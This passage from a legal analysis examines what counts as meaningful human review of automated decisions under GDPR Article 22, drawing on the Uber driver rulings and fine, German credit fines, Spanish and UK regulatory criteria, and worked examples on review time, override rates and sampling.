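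The dispute over low ratings is mainly about facts. If Uber can show that employees made the permanent deactivations, the court will have to decide whether their review was meaningful. After the 2023 judgment, Uber will probably need more than a protocol to prove that it was. Records showing that employees read the complaints behind a low rating and sometimes kept a driver on the platform would make its case much stronger.

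Uber argued that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out the other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it is misleading to divide the fine by 126 and get about €6.5 million per driver. The number also undermines any suggestion that human review was impractical, because with one permanent deactivation every three days, an employee could spend several hours on each.

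The amount reflects Uber's size as well as its conduct. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, under half of the 4% maximum. A court may annul it on appeal, since courts have annulled, or are still considering challenges to, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced by May 2026.

The authority fined Uber for having no human review at all. Another law firm, Pearl Cohen, likewise identifies the absence of any human assessment as the decisive point. PPC Land therefore overstates the connection in suggesting that the authority has turned its guidance on meaningful human intervention into enforcement. The decision does not establish how much training a reviewer needs.

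The authority also did not clearly reject the work of the risk team in Kraków. The CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud, the type of decision that the Court of Appeal examined in 2023. The fine therefore complements the judgment, since Uber lost in court because it could not prove that its reviewers had a real influence on decisions, whereas the authority fined Uber for decisions in which it found no reviewers.

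### Credit applicants and couriers

The Berlin data protection authority issued a €300,000 fine in 2023 over an automated credit refusal, and Hamburg's issued a €492,000 fine for similar conduct in 2025. Both fines were for poor explanations of the refusals, so neither regulator had to decide whether a loan officer had enough authority or training for a refusal to count as a human decision.

A good explanation can still make a later human review more effective. Suppose a bank tells an applicant only that its system considers several financial factors. The applicant has no reason to mention that an old debt belongs to someone else, and the employee who reviews the refusal may never find out. If the bank says that the debt was the main reason for the refusal, the applicant can correct the error. The German fines therefore support the information criterion indirectly, by helping people supply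 the relevant data.

PPC Land mentions three more recent credit cases. The Austrian authority ruled in September 2025 that certain automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. Two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. As PPC Land describes them, these cases concern how scores are used or explained, so they also offer little guidance on reviewers.

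Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued decisions about couriers at the food delivery companies Foodinho (2021 and 2024) and Deliveroo (2021). Couriers need a competent reviewer much as Uber's drivers do. If software marks a courier as unreliable after a missed shift, the reviewer should be able to hear that the courier had an accident, understand how the missed shift affected the courier's score, and restore the courier's access to work.

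The administrative court of Lazio, in Italy, went further in a 2019 case about an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools, and that had placed thousands of them incorrectly. According to Biber, the court held that automation could have only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions, and that software could never fully replace an inquiry by a human official. This gives the official a larger role than the 2018 guidelines do, because the official has to carry out the inquiry and not just check the result. But the court relied on the Italian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling is of little help in determining what Article 22 requires of a bank or a delivery company.

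### Why fines rarely test the reviewer

The Uber, Berlin and Hamburg fines were all for the absence of a human, poor information, or both. None depended on whether an existing reviewer was good enough. Three fines are too few to establish a rule, but they support the suspicion that fines give controllers little guidance on the quality of human review.

The authorities that looked more closely at reviewers mostly imposed no fines, as with the Austrian jobseeker algorithm, the Portuguese exam-monitoring software and the Dutch tax administration's selection tools. In the Uber case, drivers took the issue to court themselves.

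One likely reason is that the absence of a human is easier to prove than an inadequate review. If Uber's logs show that software closed an account two seconds after a rating fell below the limit, an inspector does not need to interview anyone. To prove that an employee's review was inadequate, the inspector may need training records, the files the employee saw and evidence of how often the employee caught mistakes. The law also sets no minimum for training, information or mistakes caught, so the company has more to argue about on appeal.

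This could encourage companies to appoint token reviewers. A decision with a token reviewer is still solely automated, but the breach is harder to establish than if there were no reviewer. The Court of Appeal's approach weakens this incentive, because a company that cannot show what its reviewers did may lose even if nobody proves the reviews were poor.

The table below compares the cases on each criterion. A dash means that the outcome did not depend on that criterion.

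| Case | Outcome | Authority | Competence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, District Court, 2021 | Drivers' claim rejected | Court accepted that two employees had to agree | Court accepted the team's specialist knowledge | Court accepted that the team investigated the facts |
| Uber, Court of Appeal, 2023: three drivers | Breach of Article 22 | Two-person rule did not prove real influence | Specialist team and protocols did not prove a real review | No evidence that Uber had heard the drivers |
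| Uber, Court of Appeal, 2023: driver with an interview | No breach of Article 22 | — | — | Interview made human involvement plausible |
| Ola, Court of Appeal, 2023 | Fraud score treated as an automated decision | — | — | — |
| Uber, Dutch authority, 2026 | €824.99 million fine, under appeal | No human involved | No human involved | No human involved; drivers also poorly informed |
| Credit refusal, Berlin, 2023 | €300,000 fine | — | — | Poor explanation to the applicant |
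| Credit refusals, Hamburg, 2025 | €492,000 fine | — | — | Poor explanation to applicants |

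## Questions the criteria leave open

Suppose a loan officer reviews 400 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and overrides the software in four of them. She can approve or refuse any loan, the bank has trained her well, and she can open the whole file. The reviewer passages in the 2018 guidelines don't mention time or override rates, so they don't settle whether her decisions are solely automated. The fines don't settle this either.

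### More detailed criteria from Spain and the UK

Two regulators have tried to be more precise. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published an undated blog post, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. It probably dates from around the start of 2024, because the law firm Hogan Lovells summarised it after the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, when the EU was about to adopt its AI Act. The UK regulator (ICO) has draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, dated 31 March 2026.

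| | 2018 guidelines | AEPD | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | A task or power that lets the person alter the outcome | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Ability to evaluate the decision and the system's limits | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
| Information | All the relevant data | Also how the controller collected the data and what the system left out | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
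| Pressure | Not mentioned | Independence from pressure, and diligence | Not listed |
| Time | Not mentioned | Enough for each decision | Not listed |

The AEPD uses "competence" in the legal sense of formal power and deals with knowledge separately. In its example, a judge decides a prisoner's parole application with the help of a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer who carries out the decision cannot change the prediction or the outcome, so the officer's involvement does not count.

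The Spanish guidance mainly adds two factors, pressure and time. The AEPD warns that an organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many results they can dispute.

The British draft is a less direct guide to EU law because UK law has diverged. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment of the draft, explains that the Act replaced a general prohibition with a duty to provide safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data.

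If a loan officer's review does not meet the criteria, a bank in the UK has to explain its decisions and let applicants contest them. A bank in the EU has to do the same and also qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. The ICO can therefore set a high standard for reviewers with less burden on controllers, and an EU authority might hesitate to set one as high.

The British criteria may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the draft was still not final that August, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it. UK courts will have to take the planned code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more formal weight than the EU guidelines.

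### Whether one strength can offset another weakness

The Article 29 Working Party asked for authority "and" competence, and the ICO also joined its criteria with "and". The AEPD gives an example of a reviewer who lacks only time. She has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. The AEPD concludes that this would not generally be feasible, however well qualified she is. On this reading, a reviewer must meet every criterion, and the loan officer's good training cannot make up for a lack of time.

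Other wording suggests a scale. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in its draft that a decision becomes more automated the more a human has to adapt to the algorithm. Hogan Lovells understood the Spanish factors as a way to judge whether human intervention is "substantial enough". The EDPS (2026) checklist measures the "maturity" of an institution's oversight. But under Article 22 a decision is either solely automated or not, so a scale needs a cut-off, and none of these documents provides one.

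Under the ICO's guidance, a controller "must" ensure that human involvement is active and comes before the decision applies, but the reviewer "should" meet the five criteria. A controller that falls slightly short on one criterion could therefore argue that the involvement was still meaningful.

Treating the criteria as steps in correcting a mistake makes the cumulative and graded readings easier to reconcile. To reverse a refusal based on someone else's debt, the officer has to see the record, recognise the problem and be able to act. Suppose she sees the record in 90% of such cases, recognises the problem in 50% of those, and can act on 90% of the problems she recognises. She will correct about 41% of the mistakes (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9). With better training, she might recognise 90% of the problems and correct about 73% of the mistakes. If the bank then gave her worse information, so that she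 saw the record in only half of the cases, she would again correct about 41%.

Training can therefore offset weaker information to some extent, so an experienced officer may reasonably need less time than a beginner. But if any of the three figures is zero, the reviewer corrects nothing, which is why Marta's fifteen years of experience did not help an applicant whose loan she had no power to approve.

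The most sensible reading is that each criterion has a minimum, above which a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another. In 2025, the Austrian court similarly considered the advisers' powers, training and interviews together, though it was applying the SCHUFA test.

### Each decision or the whole process

Article 22 protects a person from "a decision", which suggests that a human has to consider each person's case. The ICO says reviewers should apply its criteria "every time", and the AEPD wants reviewers to have enough time for each decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered each Uber driver's case separately and reached a different result for the one who had an interview.

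The Working Party's example of fabricated involvement gives a bank some support for a more lenient view, because it concerns someone who "routinely" applies automatically generated profiles. The UK regulator used the same word when EU law still applied in the UK, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes. Suppose the loan officer reads her files properly all week but confirms the last 20 on Friday afternoon without reading them. She doesn't do this routinely, so the bank could say that its process is sound.

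The 20 applicants would answer that nobody considered their cases. They have the better argument, because each of them holds the right individually. An authority could still treat the lapse as minor when deciding whether to fine the bank.

Most of the evidence is about the process, because an inspector cannot reconstruct what the officer thought about each of 400 files and has to rely on training records, screens and logs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the Dutch tax administration to investigate whether there was meaningful intervention "in all cases" (in translation), but the administration is testing its processes tool by tool. A good process makes it likely that someone considered a particular return, but does not prove it.

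The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the bank checks 40 of the day's 400 files, nobody reviews the other 360 decisions. The bank could instead hold all the letters until it has checked a random 40, and release the rest if it finds no more than one mistake. But if 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong, the batch will still pass about 39% of the time, and at least 19 wrong decisions will then go out. Sampling is a good way to monitor software, but it still leaves the decisions outside the sample without human review.

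Approving files in batches is different, because the officer may have read every file before she approves them together. In that case, using one click for 50 files only saves time. But if she sees only a list of names and scores, she has not considered the relevant data. The log may show a single approval in both cases, so the bank should also record when she opened each file and what she checked. Otherwise it could struggle, as Uber did, to prove that a real review took place.

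A bank might also argue that a manager decided all the cases in advance by setting a rule. The ICO accepts this argument for simple rules. For example, a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its software only applies it. The ICO does not accept the argument for a lettings platform whose software evaluates prospective tenants by their rental history and behaviour. A rule that refuses everyone with a score below 520 is closer to the lettings example, because the outcome depends on the software's evaluation of the person.

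EU law may be stricter, even about simple rules. The Working Party counted speeding fines based on camera evidence as automated decisions, although people had set the speed limit and the amount of the fines.

### How much time is enough

None of these regulators has set a minimum review time. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that a decision with less serious consequences may need less time, so 72 seconds might be enough for a €50 refund but not for a mortgage.

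An average also doesn't show how the officer divides her time among files. In an eight-hour day, she could spend 45 seconds on each of 380 simple files and almost ten minutes on each of the 20 difficult ones. That might be sensible if 45 seconds is enough to recognise a difficult file. If she spends exactly 72 seconds on every file, she evidently gives unusual applicants no extra attention.

The Spanish example of the 100 reports suggests comparing the reviewer's workload with the time needed to read the material. If a loan file takes at least three minutes to read, 400 files take at least 20 hours, so the officer cannot have read them all in eight hours.

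A controller can measure the necessary time before it starts using a system. The Dutch draft recommends testing the process with reviewers to see how long they need, using artificial data if necessary. If the bank's officers needed four minutes per file in the test and now take 72 seconds, the bank should be able to explain the difference. The officers may have become faster with practice, the bank may have improved the screen, or the officers may have stopped reading the files.

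### What an override rate can show

The officer's four overrides could be evidence of poor or excellent work, depending on how often the software is wrong.

| | Software wrong in 20 files (5%) | Software wrong in 4 files (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four overrides are right | 4 errors caught, 16 wrong decisions remain | 4 errors caught, no wrong decisions remain |
| All four overrides are mistaken | No errors caught, 24 wrong decisions in total | No errors caught, 8 wrong decisions in total |

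The share of errors she catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the software's error rate. If she overrides 1% of decisions and the software gets 5% wrong, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. If the software gets only 1% wrong, she could be catching all of them. A bank that knows the error rate can therefore use the override rate to show that a review is weak, but the override rate alone cannot show that a review is good, because it sets no lower limit on the share of errors caught.

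To estimate the error rate, the bank could ask experienced staff to reassess a random sample of files thoroughly without seeing the software's answer. If they find 10 errors in 200 files, the true error rate is probably between about 2.7% and 9%. An officer who consistently overrides 1% of files would then catch at most 11% to 37% of the errors, depending on the true rate.

The estimate depends on what counts as an error. Listing someone else's debt on an applicant's file is clearly an error, but two good officers may disagree about a self-employed applicant with an irregular income. If the bank counts every such disagreement as an error by the software, the error rate rises and the reviewer looks worse.

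An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the Dutch consultation, respondents mentioned "selective automation bias", where a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group but uses her own judgement for another. Suppose 300 of the 400 applicants are employees, 100 are self-employed, and the software is wrong about 5% of each group. If all four overrides concern employees, the officer catches at most 4 of the 15 errors about employees and none of the 5 about self-employed people.

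A high override rate is ambiguous too. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which covers reviews after a decision, says that regular reversals may point to problems with the system. They may also show that reviewers distrust it too much. People who ask for a review are also not a random sample. If 30 of 1,000 refused applicants ask for one and the bank reverses 15 refusals, that does not mean half of all the refusals were wrong, because people with an obvious mistake on their file have more reason to ask.

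The Dutch authority's draft treats the number of overrides as a "starting point for further investigation", which is about as much as that number can support. Under SCHUFA, however, a low override rate could count against the bank even if the reviewer were perfect, because the outcome would nearly always follow the software.

### Reviewers who use a second automated tool

The 2018 guidelines do not address whether a reviewer may use a second tool to check the first. The AEPD thinks reviewers need suitable applications for analysing the information, so software can support a review. For example, a program could highlight mismatched dates of birth for the officer to interpret.

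The question is harder to answer when the second tool selects which files the officer sees. Suppose the first system makes 20 errors in 400 files, and the second tool gives a different result on 30 files, including 12 of the errors. If the officer reads only those 30, she has 16 minutes for each and could catch all 12 errors. When she read all 400, she made four overrides, so she caught at most four errors.

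Applicants as a group would be better off with the second tool, but no human would consider the other 370 files. Under the ICO's reasoning on spot checks, those decisions would be solely automated. The law might therefore treat the more accurate arrangement less favourably, because Article 22 gives each person a right that a low average error rate does not satisfy.

The bank could combine the two approaches. If the officer spends 45 seconds on each of the 370 files, she still has almost seven minutes for each of the other 30. But she may pay little attention to files that two systems have already cleared. If both systems rely on the same credit record, neither will detect that a debt listed there belongs to someone else.

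### The debate over vagueness

Writing in 2022, Lazcoz and de Hert agreed with the Working Party that human intervention must be meaningful, but asked whether this merely moved the dispute to "another level of vagueness". They pointed out that there were few precedents and wanted the EDPB to issue new guidelines on the concept. Courts have since decided several important cases, including SCHUFA and the Uber appeal, but in none of them did the court say how much time a reviewer needs or how the criteria combine.

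Vague criteria let controllers choose a convenient interpretation. Some scholars relied on a 2014 German judgment about SCHUFA, decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, to argue that even nominal human involvement could keep a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert rejected that view as contrary to the guidelines.

UK figures on human involvement in AI decisions depend on how organisations describe their own practices. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but checking that one organisation considers significant may be cursory by another's standards. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations instead describe their systems as decision support, which is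 correct only if their human involvement is meaningful.

Lazcoz and de Hert suggested rewriting Article 22 so that it covers automated processing "without meaningful human intervention". The UK has since adopted a very similar definition. The ICO still concluded that organisations needed guidance on what meaningful involvement is, so adding the word "meaningful" to the law does not remove the uncertainty.

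The main argument for leaving the criteria open is that decisions differ too much for one fixed standard. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers the context of each case decisive. A minimum review time of four minutes, for example, could be longer than needed for a parking permit but far too short for a custody report.

Numerical thresholds would also invite box-ticking. If the law required four minutes per file, an officer could comply by leaving each file open for four minutes without reading it. A minimum override rate would be worse. If it were 2%, the loan officer would have to override eight decisions a day. On a day when the software made only four errors, she would have to reverse at least four correct decisions.

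These objections are weaker against a threshold that only identifies clear failures. The EDPB could say, for example, that a decision is presumed to be solely automated if the reviewer had less time than it takes to read the file, unless the controller can show otherwise. The controller would measure the reading time for its own files, so a parking permit and a custody report would have different limits. Meeting the limit would not prove that a review was meaningful, so controllers would be less tempted to treat it as a target.

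A threshold could also set how many test cases a controller needs before it relies on a reviewer's detection rate, or how long it must keep review logs, but it could not determine whether a missing document was relevant or whether an officer felt free to disagree with her employer's software.

The EDPB could answer several of the open questions without specifying a number. It could state, for example, that every decision needs its own review, or that a second tool may not choose which files a human reads. A bank could then design its process accordingly.
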